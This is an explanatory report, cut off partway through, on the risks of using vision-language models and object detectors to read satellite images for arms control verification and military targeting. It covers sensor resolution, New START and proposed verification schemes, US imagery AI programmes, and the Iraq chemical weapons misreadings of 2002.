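# Risks of using multimodal AI for treaty verification and military imagery analysis

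## Overhead images, treaty monitoring and the models that read them

Since the early Cold War, governments have used pictures from aircraft and satellites to count one another's weapons. Imagery analysts compare new pictures with old ones and report changes, such as a new missile silo, a bomber missing from its base, or a convoy near a border. Political leaders use these reports to judge whether another state is complying with an arms control treaty, and military commanders use them to choose targets.

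Vision-language models (VLMs) are AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in ordinary prose. Armed forces, companies and researchers have proposed using them for some of the work of image analysts, and some already do. The models are attractive largely because satellites return far more images than people can examine. But a model may describe a fuel truck as a missile launcher, and do so as fluently as when it is right. Such an error could contribute to a false accusation of cheating on a treaty or a strike on the wrong target, while the opposite error could leave a real violation unnoticed.

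### What an overhead image can show

Optical (or electro-optical) sensors work like a digital camera with a very long lens. They record sunlight reflected from the ground, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Infrared sensors record wavelengths too long for the eye to see. Near-infrared light is also mostly reflected sunlight, and it helps analysts tell living plants from green paint or netting. Thermal infrared is heat that objects give off themselves, so it can reveal a running engine at night, though cloud still blocks it. Thermal images are also blurrier because, with the same mirror at the same height, the size of the smallest visible detail is proportional to the wavelength. A thermal image at 10 micrometres is therefore about twenty times coarser than an image in green light at 0.5 micrometres.

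A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite sends microwave pulses to the ground and records the echoes. A computer combines the echoes from a stretch of the orbit into an image as sharp as one from an antenna far longer than any satellite could carry. SAR supplies its own illumination, so it works at night, and it also works through cloud. Metal objects stand out. Brightness depends on how strongly a surface returns the pulse towards the satellite, so a smooth runway appears black. Tall structures seem to lean towards the sensor. Someone who has only studied photographs will misread such an image, and so will a model trained mostly on photographs.

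Ground resolution is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. The resolution an analyst needs depends on the question. Morić and Korda (2025) reprint a 1996 US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency table in *Inspections without Inspectors*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. Some of the table's rows follow, in metres per pixel. Detection means locating a class of object, general identification means determining its broad type, precise identification means distinguishing kinds within that type, and description covers size, layout and equipment counts.

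| Target | Detection | General identification | Precise identification | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines and surface ships | 10 to 30 | 4.5 to 6 | 0.6 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Aircraft | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Missile sites | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Vehicles | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Rockets and artillery | 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The table's figures are rules of thumb for trained people, drawn from sources of the 1970s and 1980s, and may not hold for a model. They also depend on the object's size. On a separate US rating scale, cited by Morić and Korda, the vehicles and equipment for loading a missile silo can be made out at a resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 metres. That is coarser than the table's 1.5 metres for a vehicle, presumably because missile transporters and cranes are so large.

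The sharpest standard commercial satellite images have a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which is enough to find a bomber but sometimes too coarse to show the details that matter to a treaty. American B-52 bombers that can carry nuclear weapons have a fin about 30 centimetres long on each side of the fuselage, which the non-nuclear ones lack. Each fin fills a single pixel in these images. Morić and Korda also show a commercial image of a submarine with its missile hatches open, where the five bumps visible in the tubes could be loaded missile canisters or protective water seals. Government satellites capture finer detail. In August 2019 President Trump posted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch, from which outside analysts worked out that American reconnaissance satellites have a resolution of 10 centimetres or finer.

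Revisit time, the gap between one usable image of a place and the next, matters as much as sharpness. Digging a silo takes long enough, and throws up enough earth (about 1,100 cubic metres for an American Minuteman silo), that occasional images will catch it. Over about two months in 2021, several teams outside government disclosed hundreds of new silos in northern China that they had found in satellite images. Loading a missile is much quicker. Morić and Korda cite a Sandia National Laboratories estimate of about 12 hours for the Russian SS-18. If usable images arrive 48 hours apart and the crew loads at a random moment, the chance that any image catches the work is 12/48, or one in four. Satellite orbits are predictable, so a crew that knows them can load between images and reduce that chance to zero. To be sure of catching the work, the gap between images must be shorter than the loading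 time. Morić and Korda report simulations in which commercial satellites alone meet this requirement.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting and reading evidence about what a state is doing, such as reporting that an image shows a missile canister inside an open silo. Verification is the further step of judging from that evidence whether the state is keeping an agreement. An image is never enough for that by itself.

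New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. A silo counted towards the 800 even when empty, but it added to the 700 only if it held a missile, so a mistake about its contents would have affected the 700 count but not the 800. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead regardless of its load, so an analyst only had to find the bomber. For missiles, the treaty counted the actual number of reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. These sit under the missile's nose cover, where satellites cannot see them, so the two sides relied on inspectors to count them.

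The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) divides verification into five parts: treaty language, monitoring, analysis of the data, evaluation, and resolution of any dispute. Analysts' findings can be ambiguous, and political leaders then have to decide whether the ambiguities amount to a violation, which is why the study calls evaluation "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". The later parts all depend on clear treaty language. The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited deployed strategic warheads to 2,200 but contained no agreed definition of which warheads counted, so, according to the Congressional Research Service, even data from inspections under an earlier treaty could not have verified compliance.

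Leaders also choose how small a breach they want to be able to catch. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration asked for "effective verification", which also covered lesser breaches that might need only a political response. The Congressional Research Service found that, in practice, officials defending treaties before the Senate applied the two standards in much the same way. The difference still matters for machine reading of images because a stricter standard gives more weight to small, ambiguous findings, which are the most likely to be misread.

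### National technical means, from SALT to the end of New START

Most of the evidence comes from what diplomats call national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors used to monitor an agreement. After failing to agree on how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on these means for the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026). The phrase "national technical means" first appeared in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. *National Blindness & National Technical Means* (Krepon, 2010) describes it as a polite way of saying "spy satellites".

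Article XII of that treaty set rules that later agreements copied. Each side would use its national technical means in keeping with international law, and would not interfere with the other side's or impede them through deliberate concealment. Blinding a satellite with a laser would violate the ban on interference, and roofing over a new silo to hide it could violate the ban on concealment. The companion agreement on offensive missiles, SALT I, contained the same language. Neither text defined which systems qualified as national technical means. Morić and Korda explain this omission as a way to protect intelligence sources and to keep the other side unsure of what the satellites could do.

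SALT II, signed in 1979, went further. It restricted the encryption of test-flight data and required externally visible differences between similar weapons under different limits, such as bombers with and without nuclear cruise missiles. The US Senate never ratified it, but both sides observed its terms until 1986 without any on-site inspections. Treaties signed in 1987 and 1991 then supplemented satellites with inspectors, detailed data exchanges and notifications. Baker reviews the results in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) and finds no known major failure in the strongest of these combined systems, including New START's, though undetected violations would not appear in the record.

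New START kept the ban on concealment in its Article X but exempted "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases" (bases for land-based intercontinental missiles) and shelters that protect weapons from the weather. A roof over a mobile launcher at its home base was therefore lawful, and an analyst or a model could describe the roof correctly and still be wrong to call it a breach.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and inspections. In January 2025 the US State Department still assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect significant violations without inspectors. The assessment gives their view some support, but American analysts were working from more than a decade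 of exchanged data, and a finding of no large breach is little evidence of whether they would have caught a small one.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and as of early December nothing has replaced it. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Two days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. If that deal existed, it ran out in August. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable and no plan for arms control talks (The Korea Times,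 *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) confirms that no negotiations are under way.

The treaty's promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites lapsed along with its limits, as Wilson points out in *A New Era*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* argues that the promise also reassured each government that the other was not attacking its early-warning systems, and that analysts who now see an early-warning satellite go blind could suspect an attack. Both states still watch each other by satellite, but they no longer have inspectors to check a doubtful reading or a treaty commission in which to ask about it. Morić and Korda propose "cooperative technical means", under which states would expose weapons to satellites on request.

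### How a detector and a vision-language model process an image

Object detectors are the older kind of model used to read overhead images. Developers choose a fixed list of labels, such as "bomber", "fighter" and "helicopter", and train the detector on thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each object and labeled it. Given a new image, the detector returns boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. The user sets a threshold and discards every box that scores below it. The score ranks detections, but without a separate check, a score of 0.9 cannot be assumed to mean a 90 percent chance of being right.

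Testing such a system is simple in principle. Suppose an airfield holds 20 bombers, and the detector marks 22 objects as bombers, 18 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, is 18/22, or 82 percent. Its recall, the share of real bombers that it found, is 18/20, or 90 percent. Raising the detection threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. Anyone with the same labelled images can repeat the test and get the same numbers.

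A VLM reaches its answer by a longer route, and designs vary, but most follow these steps:

1. Software resizes the image or cuts it into tiles, then divides each piece into small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side.
2. A network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers in the light of the other patches, so that the numbers for a wing also reflect the fuselage beside it.
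3. A further layer converts the results into image tokens, in the same numerical format that a language model uses for text tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
4. The language model takes the image tokens together with the user's question and calculates a probability for every possible next text token.
5. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

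The first step can discard detail that the satellite captured. At 30 centimetres per pixel, an image of an air base 3 kilometres across is 10,000 pixels wide. If the software shrinks it to about 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers 3 metres. According to the 1996 table, an analyst could then still detect aircraft but could not identify even their general type, and could not detect vehicles. Splitting the image into tiles keeps the detail but uses many more tokens, and a system that handles each tile separately never processes the base as a whole.

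The last two steps explain both the fluency and one source of error. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the image, the question and the words already written:

P(answer | image, question) = P(w₁ | image, question) × P(w₂ | image, question, w₁) × …

This formula does not require the image to outweigh the text. Once the text contains "missile base", the model is more likely to write "launcher", whether or not the image shows one. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for output that the image contradicts or does not support.

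A multimodal model can do much that an object detector cannot. An analyst can ask it in plain language about an object that isn't on a predefined list, have it compare images from two dates, or ask for the reasons behind a conclusion. A detector with no label for a missile transporter will ignore it or mislabel it, and it cannot relate a crane, a truck and an open silo door to one another. The model's stated reasons deserve some caution, because it generates them token by token like the rest of its output, and they may not match the computation that produced the conclusion.

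Users of a VLM give up the fixed output of a detector. To score the sentence "several large aircraft, probably bombers, are parked on the northern apron, and activity appears elevated", a tester must first decide how many aircraft "several" allows, whether "probably" makes an error less serious, and what level of activity counts as normal. The answer may also change if the question is reworded, or if the same question is run again on a system that picks tokens partly at random. Developers can require the model to return only a count or a set of boxes and then test it much as they would a detector, but only on questions they have fixed in advance. When questions are open, an analyst can ask anything, including whether a site violates a treaty. The model will usually answer, and the analyst has then moved from monitoring to verification, perhaps without noticing.

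## Proposals and existing systems for machine reading of satellite images

Governments and researchers want AI to do four tasks with overhead images. Two images of the same Russian air base, from consecutive days, illustrate them:

1. Find an object. The model marks every aircraft on the base.
2. Name its type. It labels eight of the aircraft as heavy bombers.
3. Describe a change. It reports eight bombers on Monday and five on Tuesday.
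4. Judge what the change means. It concludes that three bombers have left for an exercise, for an attack, or for a base where a treaty forbids them.

An analyst can check the marks, labels and counts against the images, but the judgement also depends on facts the images don't show. New START, for example, let a state keep heavy bombers at an undeclared base temporarily if it notified the other side of any stay over 24 hours. An analyst who saw bombers at such a base would have had to check the notifications before concluding that the state had breached the treaty.

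Object detectors find and name objects, and a simple program can compare their counts from two dates. A VLM will attempt all four tasks in a single answer, so its mistakes can accumulate. If it did each task correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all four right in 81 percent of cases (0.95⁴).

### Cooperative technical means

Morić and Korda propose cooperative technical means as an interim agreement. Because Russia refuses inspections, the United States and Russia would rely on satellites until relations improve enough for inspectors to return. They would first reaffirm New START's limits, resume data exchanges and notifications, and promise again not to interfere with each other's satellites. Each would then expose weapons to the other's satellites on request. An informal deal would need no ratification, and other nuclear states could join it.

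The case for a fallback has grown since New START expired and the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the treaty-based approach of the superpower era is unlikely to work with three nuclear "peers".

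To check whether a silo holds a missile, the inspecting state would choose the silo and a time window, and the host would open the door for a passing satellite. The host would do the same with the hatches of a submarine in port. An image with a resolution of 1.2 to 2.5 metres is enough to show an open silo door, but the contents are much harder to see. Morić and Korda do not know whether commercial satellites could reliably show if a missile is inside, but they think a government satellite with 10-centimetre resolution could in good weather. A dishonest host might still put an inflatable missile in an empty silo or cover a real missile. Hosts could make the contents easier to identify by painting the missile's nose cover a distinctive colour, lighting the silo or placing a radar reflector in an empty one. Morić and Korda do not propose using AI for this step.

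AI would have its largest role at air bases. Radar satellites would image the bases in all weather, and an algorithm would detect, classify and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read a code painted on each bomber's wing or fuselage. Human inspectors would then compare the codes with the declared locations. Morić and Korda illustrate this with 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo air base in Russia, in which an algorithm picked out and classified airplanes and helicopters. The example shows that the method can work, but one base is little evidence of how often it would fail. The painted code is a useful safeguard because inspectors can use it to catch a wrong label. Whether the other side would accept an algorithm's count as evidence is a separate problem, discussed in the section on false alarms.

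Mobile missile launchers would carry similar codes, or a simpler mark for each base that crews could cover or remove before going on patrol. A base mark would let inspectors count launchers but not tell them apart. Morić and Korda concede that neither kind of mark would fully confirm how many launchers a state has, or where they are. Inspectors had the same difficulty under New START. After the United States announced an inspection, Russia had an hour to lock down the base, which was often long enough to drive the launchers out.

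For warheads, the host would remove the nose cover from a missile chosen by the other side and leave the re-entry vehicles exposed until a satellite had passed. People would count them, again with no stated role for AI. Resolution may be a problem, because the 1996 table that Morić and Korda reprint gives 3 centimetres for describing and counting nuclear weapons components, which is finer than the 10 centimetres they expect from government satellites. A coarser image might be enough, since whole re-entry vehicles are probably larger than many of the components the table's compilers had in mind. Analysts could not tell a warhead from a decoy even with a perfect image, so a satellite count gives only an upper limit on the number of warheads. New START's inspectors could use radiation detectors to check an object that the host said was non-nuclear. Morić and Korda's alternative is to assign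 every missile a fixed number of warheads, as New START did for bombers. Analysts would then only have to count launchers, which is much easier from orbit.

The last step concerns weapons in storage, including Russia's 1,000 to 2,000 non-strategic warheads. States would declare their stores and ban unannounced traffic of large vehicles around them. Satellites do not watch continuously, so inspectors would look for traces left between passes. Radar can reveal very slight ones. Each echo has a phase, meaning the point in the wave's cycle at which it arrives. If the ground moves a distance Δd towards or away from the satellite between two passes, the phase shifts by

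Δφ = 4πΔd/λ

where λ is the radar's wavelength. At 3.1 centimetres, a common wavelength for commercial radar satellites, a movement of 1 millimetre shifts the phase by about 23 degrees. Software compares the echoes from each small patch of ground on the two passes and scores their similarity, or coherence, from 0 to 1. A truck crossing a sandy road disturbs the surface and leaves a track of low coherence, even if no satellite was overhead when it passed. Morić and Korda show such tracks from military vehicles near a base at Yelnya in Russia before the invasion of Ukraine.

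AI-supported algorithms would search these comparisons and alert inspectors to unusual activity. Hosts could help by covering access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, and by blocking bunker gates with concrete that only heavy equipment could move. Inspectors still could not tell from a track what the vehicle carried. Morić and Korda accept that a state could move a few weapons unnoticed, but argue that a large build-up would remain visible. They also accept that their scheme would at first be less likely than inspections to catch cheating.

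None of these steps requires a VLM, and none uses a model to judge whether a state has broken the agreement. The alert about unusual traffic comes closest to a machine judgement, because somebody has to decide in advance how much traffic is normal.

### Demonstrative verification

Cooperative technical means still require an agreement between two governments. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Patton and Podvig ask what a state could prove by itself. Under "demonstrative verification", a state announces a limit, publishes a procedure for showing that it complies, and carries out the procedure where anyone with commercial satellite images can check it.

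In Patton and Podvig's main example, a state with 300 silos promises to load no more than 100 of them. It publishes the locations of all 300 and draws up a secret list of 200 empty ones. It then uses a hash function to scramble each entry and publishes the results. Outsiders cannot work out a silo's name from the scrambled text, but they can detect any later change to the entry. Every six months, a public source of random numbers selects two entries. The state reveals both, a further random choice picks one, and the state opens that silo the next day. For the public source, Patton and Podvig suggest one at the University of Chile, which draws on earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport.

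If the state secretly keeps 150 missiles loaded, only 150 silos are empty, so 50 of the 200 entries must be false. If those entries name loaded silos, each demonstration has a one-in-four chance of picking one, and eight demonstrations over four years have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.75⁸). But the state could instead list 50 empty silos twice. Drawing two entries is meant to expose such duplicates, yet both would name the same silo only about once in 400 draws. Patton and Podvig acknowledge that this chance is small.

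The one-day notice also looks too long. Patton and Podvig estimate that removing the warheads takes at least several hours, and removing the missile several more, so a practised crew might empty a silo in time. Satellites would have to watch the chosen silo overnight. Their argument is more convincing for a state that tries to empty all 50 extra silos before each demonstration and refill them afterwards, because that would take 100 loading and unloading operations every six months, which would be hard to hide.

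They are more doubtful than Morić and Korda that satellite images can show what is inside a silo. In existing optical images of open silos, they write, it is hard to tell whether a missile is inside, and radar images take more expertise to read. So they propose leaving the cover open for a long time. Missiles and warheads need a controlled environment, and a state would be unlikely to expose them to the weather for long, so a cover left open that long would be evidence that the silo is empty. Another option is to livestream the opening and paint a pattern beside the silo. Satellites could photograph the pattern a week or more later to confirm the location.

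For weapons in storage, a state could place barriers fitted with radar reflectors in front of its bunkers. It is less certain that radar could detect that somebody had moved a barrier and put it back, especially if conditions on the ground changed between images. Patton and Podvig outline an experiment to test this.

The study does not involve AI, but the open cover suggests a safer way to use it. The host arranges the site so that an observer only has to find a large, simple object, and people agree beforehand on what its presence will mean. A detector could find the object, and anyone could check the result by eye.

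Other researchers are considering a larger role for AI. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US non-profit, scheduled an online event for 26 October on AI analysis of satellite images, *Opportunities & Risks of AI-driven Satellite Computer Vision for Nuclear Weapons Monitoring* (2026). The term "computer vision" covers detectors as well as newer models. The organization's profile of one of its fellows, *Sara Al-Sayed*, describes research on how biased training data might distort the reading of strategic weapons. For instance, a model trained mostly on images of American and Russian missile bases might do worse on Chinese ones.

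### Systems in use and in development

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite images for the armed forces and political leaders. Its best-known AI programme is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. NGA took over its imagery and mapping parts in January 2023. Maven uses object detectors on a very large scale. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, its computer vision finds and identifies objects in images and video, directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time, and feeds its detections into other military systems. NGA credits Maven with improving models "to meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but gives no test figures with the claim. NGA has also started a pilot scheme to accredit such models. A later section examines Maven's part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

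NGA plans to go further with ASPEN, a five-year modernisation programme that began in May 2023. ASPEN aims to establish what normal activity looks like at known sites, search for unfamiliar activity elsewhere and anticipate events. NGA also expects generative AI to add reasoning and search features and to help discover new types of object. Anticipating an event involves judging what a change means. According to Breaking Defense's *AI 'blueprint' coming soon to NGA to help 'operationalize' GEOINT* (2026), the agency's director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said in May that AI handles volume, speed and pattern recognition, while asking "What does this actually mean?" remains human work. Her position is compatible with ASPEN's aim of anticipating events if analysts treat a machine's forecast as a prompt for their own analysis, but it is less clear whether they will do so under pressure.

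Researchers at a university and a defence contractor in Arizona want a VLM to explain what is happening at a construction site, how the work is progressing and what the site may become. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) sets out this aim and starts from sites that people have already located and labelled. In one sample output, a finished building "is likely a data center".

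One project took 21,837 images from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites with a resolution of up to 10 metres, and turned their existing labels into questions and answers. Each image has three questions, on building type, construction phase and location. Pairing images of the same site from different dates produced about 2.3 million further examples, in which the model must identify which image came first or what changed. During training, a modest open model with about 7 billion parameters in its language component receives two dated images at once. For now the answers come from fixed lists of options such as "site preparation" or "active construction", which makes them easy to score.

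Ramirez and colleagues report the data and the training method but no final test results, so the project shows what developers intend more than what the model can do. A weak model would also look good on this data, because about 65 percent of the construction-phase labels are "active construction". A model that always gave that answer would score about 65 percent without using the image. The labels do not indicate military purpose either, since "industrial" covers factories, power plants and warehouses. Each pixel is 10 metres wide, so a Minuteman silo, which is 7.6 metres across, is smaller than one pixel.

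The same study surveys other VLMs for overhead images. GeoChat, from 2023, answers questions about a scene and points to objects in it. BTCChat describes the differences between two images, IFShip identifies ship types and gives reasons, and SAMChat describes missile sites (see the section on hallucination). VLMs are being tried on tasks that detectors have long done, and on writing descriptions, which detectors cannot do.

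Adamowski's *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery* (2026) reports that Poland's military has hired the Polish company SATIM, which specialises in AI tools for radar, to supply software that analyses satellite images automatically. The headline also lists Germany as a customer. According to The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026), researchers trained a Chinese model for satellite images on 16 Nvidia A800 chips. The American broadcaster CNBC linked the model to a satellite that Iran reportedly used to watch US bases, but the available records do not establish whether Iran used the model or which of the four tasks the model performs.

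| Proposal or system | What AI would do or does | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative technical means: air bases | Find and name bombers | Object detector |
| Cooperative technical means: weapon stores | Flag a change | Change-detection algorithm |
| Cooperative technical means: open silos, exposed warheads | Nothing specified | None; people read the images |
| Demonstrative verification | Nothing | None; people read the images |
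| Maven's imagery functions | Find and name objects | Object detectors |
| ASPEN | Describe changes, anticipate events | Not specified |
| The Arizona construction project | Name and describe; eventually judge | VLM |
| SATIM's radar software | Probably find and name objects | Probably object detectors |

### The case for automation

The usual argument for machine reading is the volume of data. Bredenkamp (2026), in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, told Congress in April that the data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. That implies growth of at least 20 percent a year, and no agency is likely to expand its analyst staff that fast.

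Rough figures suggest that the volume of images is a strong argument for machine reading when searching large areas, but a fairly weak one when watching declared sites. The United States has about 450 missile silos. To be sure of catching a 12-hour loading operation, another state would need more than two images of each silo a day, or about 330,000 a year. If an analyst spent two minutes on each, the total would be about 11,000 hours, or a year's work for six people, which a government that wanted to verify a treaty could afford. Searching for undeclared silos in China would mean covering about 9.6 million square kilometres. At 10 square kilometres a minute, a single search would take 16,000 hours, or nearly nine people for a year, and repeating it every week would take about 460 people.

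*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, argues for wider military use of machine reading. It describes the technology as ready and the agencies' continued reliance on mainly human work as "a strategic vulnerability". SCSP describes two functions as proven: detecting changes from a known baseline and monitoring objects over time. Neither requires a machine to judge what a change means, so even if SCSP is right, its argument does not extend to a VLM that interprets a site.

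Fast image analysis is most useful in war, where a mobile launcher may have moved by the time an analyst opens the image. War also leaves the least time to correct a mistake. Treaty monitoring is usually less urgent, because a state needs months to dig a silo field and an image of a crane loading a missile is still evidence a week later.

The best argument for using machine reading in arms control may be that it would widen access to image analysis. Most governments can buy commercial images but have few people trained to read them, so in a dispute they have to rely on what a major power chooses to show them. Small teams can already achieve a great deal. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda 2026) reports that outside researchers found 320 silos in China in 2021. Software that narrowed the search could help a small foreign ministry or an international body do similar work. Because the images are commercial,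 the ministry or body could also publish its evidence without exposing a secret satellite.

Labelled examples are expensive, though the computing need not be if 16 chips were enough for the Chinese model. According to a report that NGA links to, the agency planned to spend more than $700 million on having people label images to train its models. Few states could pay for that, and a VLM appeals to the others partly because it will answer questions about objects that nobody has labelled for it. A government with no imagery analysts of its own would gain the most from those answers but be least able to check them.

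## Seeing an object and inferring its purpose: past misreadings

Experienced analysts with sharp images and months to study them have also reached badly wrong conclusions. In the best-documented cases, they mostly saw what was there but misjudged its purpose.

An analyst who reports a tanker truck beside a bunker is making an observation, which a second analyst can check against the image and perhaps a few reference photographs of trucks. If the analyst adds that the truck is a decontamination vehicle, so the bunker holds chemical weapons, that is an inference. It depends on beliefs about who uses such trucks and why, which nobody can check by looking harder at the picture. Analysts easily move from observation to inference without noticing, because many ordinary labels name a function rather than a shape. Someone who writes "decontamination vehicle" instead of "tanker truck" has already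 inferred the truck's purpose, and the next reader may assume that the image shows it.

The three cases below concern misreadings of the purpose of an object or a site. Investigators studied them because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often analysts err in general, but they do show in unusual detail where the errors arose. Analysts can also mistake one building for another, as happened before American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 (see the section on the Minab school strike).

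### Tanker trucks in Iraq

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They wrote that Iraq had chemical weapons, had resumed making mustard gas and three nerve agents, and had probably stockpiled between 100 and 500 tonnes, much of it added in the past year. Two years earlier they had put the stockpile at 100 tonnes or less and had seen no sign of large-scale production. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign of later production.

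The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) examined how the agencies changed their minds. So did the *Case Study* on Iraq by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission that reported in 2005. Both traced the new judgement about production mainly to overhead images. From March 2002, analysts saw trucks carrying material to and from ammunition depots, and at about 11 sites they noticed features they associated with chemical weapons. The table compares their reading with the innocent explanations in the two reports.

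| In the images | Pre-war reading | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A distinctive "Samarra-type" tanker truck | Decontamination vehicle accompanying chemical weapons | Water supply or firefighting |
| Unusual security | Special Republican Guard protecting the weapons | People doing odd jobs at the depot |
| Topsoil scraped away around a store | Removal of chemical traces | Routine fire prevention |
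| Repeated truck movements | Chemical munitions on their way to army units | Conventional ammunition and maintenance |

The tanker mattered most, because Iraq had regularly used that type with chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the 1991 Gulf War. The WMD Commission reconstructs the argument in four steps:

1. Samarra-type tankers are at suspect depots.
2. Their presence means that chemical weapons are there.
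3. The tankers are involved on such a scale that Iraq must already have issued the weapons to its forces.
4. If the forces have them, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

Only the first step is an observation. Suppose an analyst had given each of the other three a 70 percent chance of being right, provided the step before it was right. The chance that all three were right would then have been only 34 percent (0.7³). The commission's main criticism was that analysts built one assessment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of each layer. The agencies estimated the size of the stockpile in the same way. According to the Senate committee, they raised their figure largely because of suspected shipments at one place, the al-Musayyib barracks. They reasoned that if Iraq was moving chemical weapons, it must recently have made some. The finished estimate listed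 Iraq's possession of chemical weapons under "high confidence". The next section describes the rules on stating confidence that followed.

The analysts most needed to know how often the same tanker stood beside ordinary ammunition. If it were present at nine in ten chemical shipments and six in ten conventional ones, seeing it would multiply the odds of the chemical explanation by only 1.5. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that the vehicle could be a water truck for fire safety, which conventional munitions also need. NGA, then called the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, had raised a similar doubt in July 2002. It noted that the decontamination vehicle resembled something else, redacted in the published report, but was still unwilling to discount the truck as a warning sign. At other depots that spring and summer, analysts attributed most of the truck movements to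 conventional munitions.

Analysts had little other evidence to test this reading. The Senate committee received no report predating the estimate that confirmed a link between the movements and chemical weapons. Human sources had alleged new production, but analysts rated none of them highly reliable. One source described a castor oil factory that could make sarin. Analysts knew that castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, but took the report to mean that the factory could make both. A CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from confidence about biological ones. The confidence about biological weapons rested largely on a fabricator code-named Curveball.

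The suspicion was reasonable. Iraq had used chemical weapons and lied about its work on the nerve agent VX. After the 1991 war, the agencies had also discovered an Iraqi nuclear programme far larger than they had believed possible, so they had recent experience of underestimating Iraq's weapons programmes. The WMD Commission accepts all this but faults the analysts for treating a hypothesis as a presumption, until they in effect required evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Overhead images could hardly supply such evidence. NGA itself had cautioned that imagery alone can neither prove nor disprove a link to chemical weapons.

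People on the ground corrected the error. The Survey Group investigated the 11 sites, thoroughly searched the two with the strongest indications, and found no chemical munitions. NGA then reexamined its images of al-Musayyib, using interviews with the site's former commanders, and concluded that the images showed conventional maintenance and logistics. Some of the other image evidence remained ambiguous even after the war.

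### More images, more trucks

Analysts also believed that truck traffic at the depots had grown from March 2002, the month the United States expanded its imaging of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites. Its imaging of Iraq's weapons programmes more than doubled over 2001 and 2002. American satellites had not regularly photographed al-Musayyib before, and not all the analysts knew about the change.

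A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Let a tanker stand at a depot on a share *p* of days, and let a satellite take *n* images on different, randomly chosen days. Then

expected sightings = n × p

chance of at least one sighting = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the tanker truck is there one day in ten and the satellite takes two images in a year, analysts can expect 0.2 sightings and have a 19 percent chance of seeing the truck at least once. With 30 images the next year, they can expect three sightings and have a 96 percent chance. Expected sightings rise fifteenfold because the satellite takes more images, even though the truck is there no more often than before.

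Analysts can correct for this by dividing sightings by images, which gives 0.1 in both years. The correction requires a record of the images without sightings, and it works only for places that satellites already photographed fairly often. The WMD Commission draws the same distinction. A rise at a regularly watched site could be evidence of a change in Iraqi behaviour, but new sightings at a previously unwatched depot could not, because analysts had no earlier rate for comparison. Even a corrected rate will mislead if operators photograph a depot only when they have heard of activity there.

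The commission concludes that some of the increase may have been an illusion, and that the failure to check probably contributed to the mistaken judgement about production. Gaps in coverage had misled American analysts before, during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s (see the section on how a wrong reading could lead to an accusation or an attack).

### The images at the Security Council

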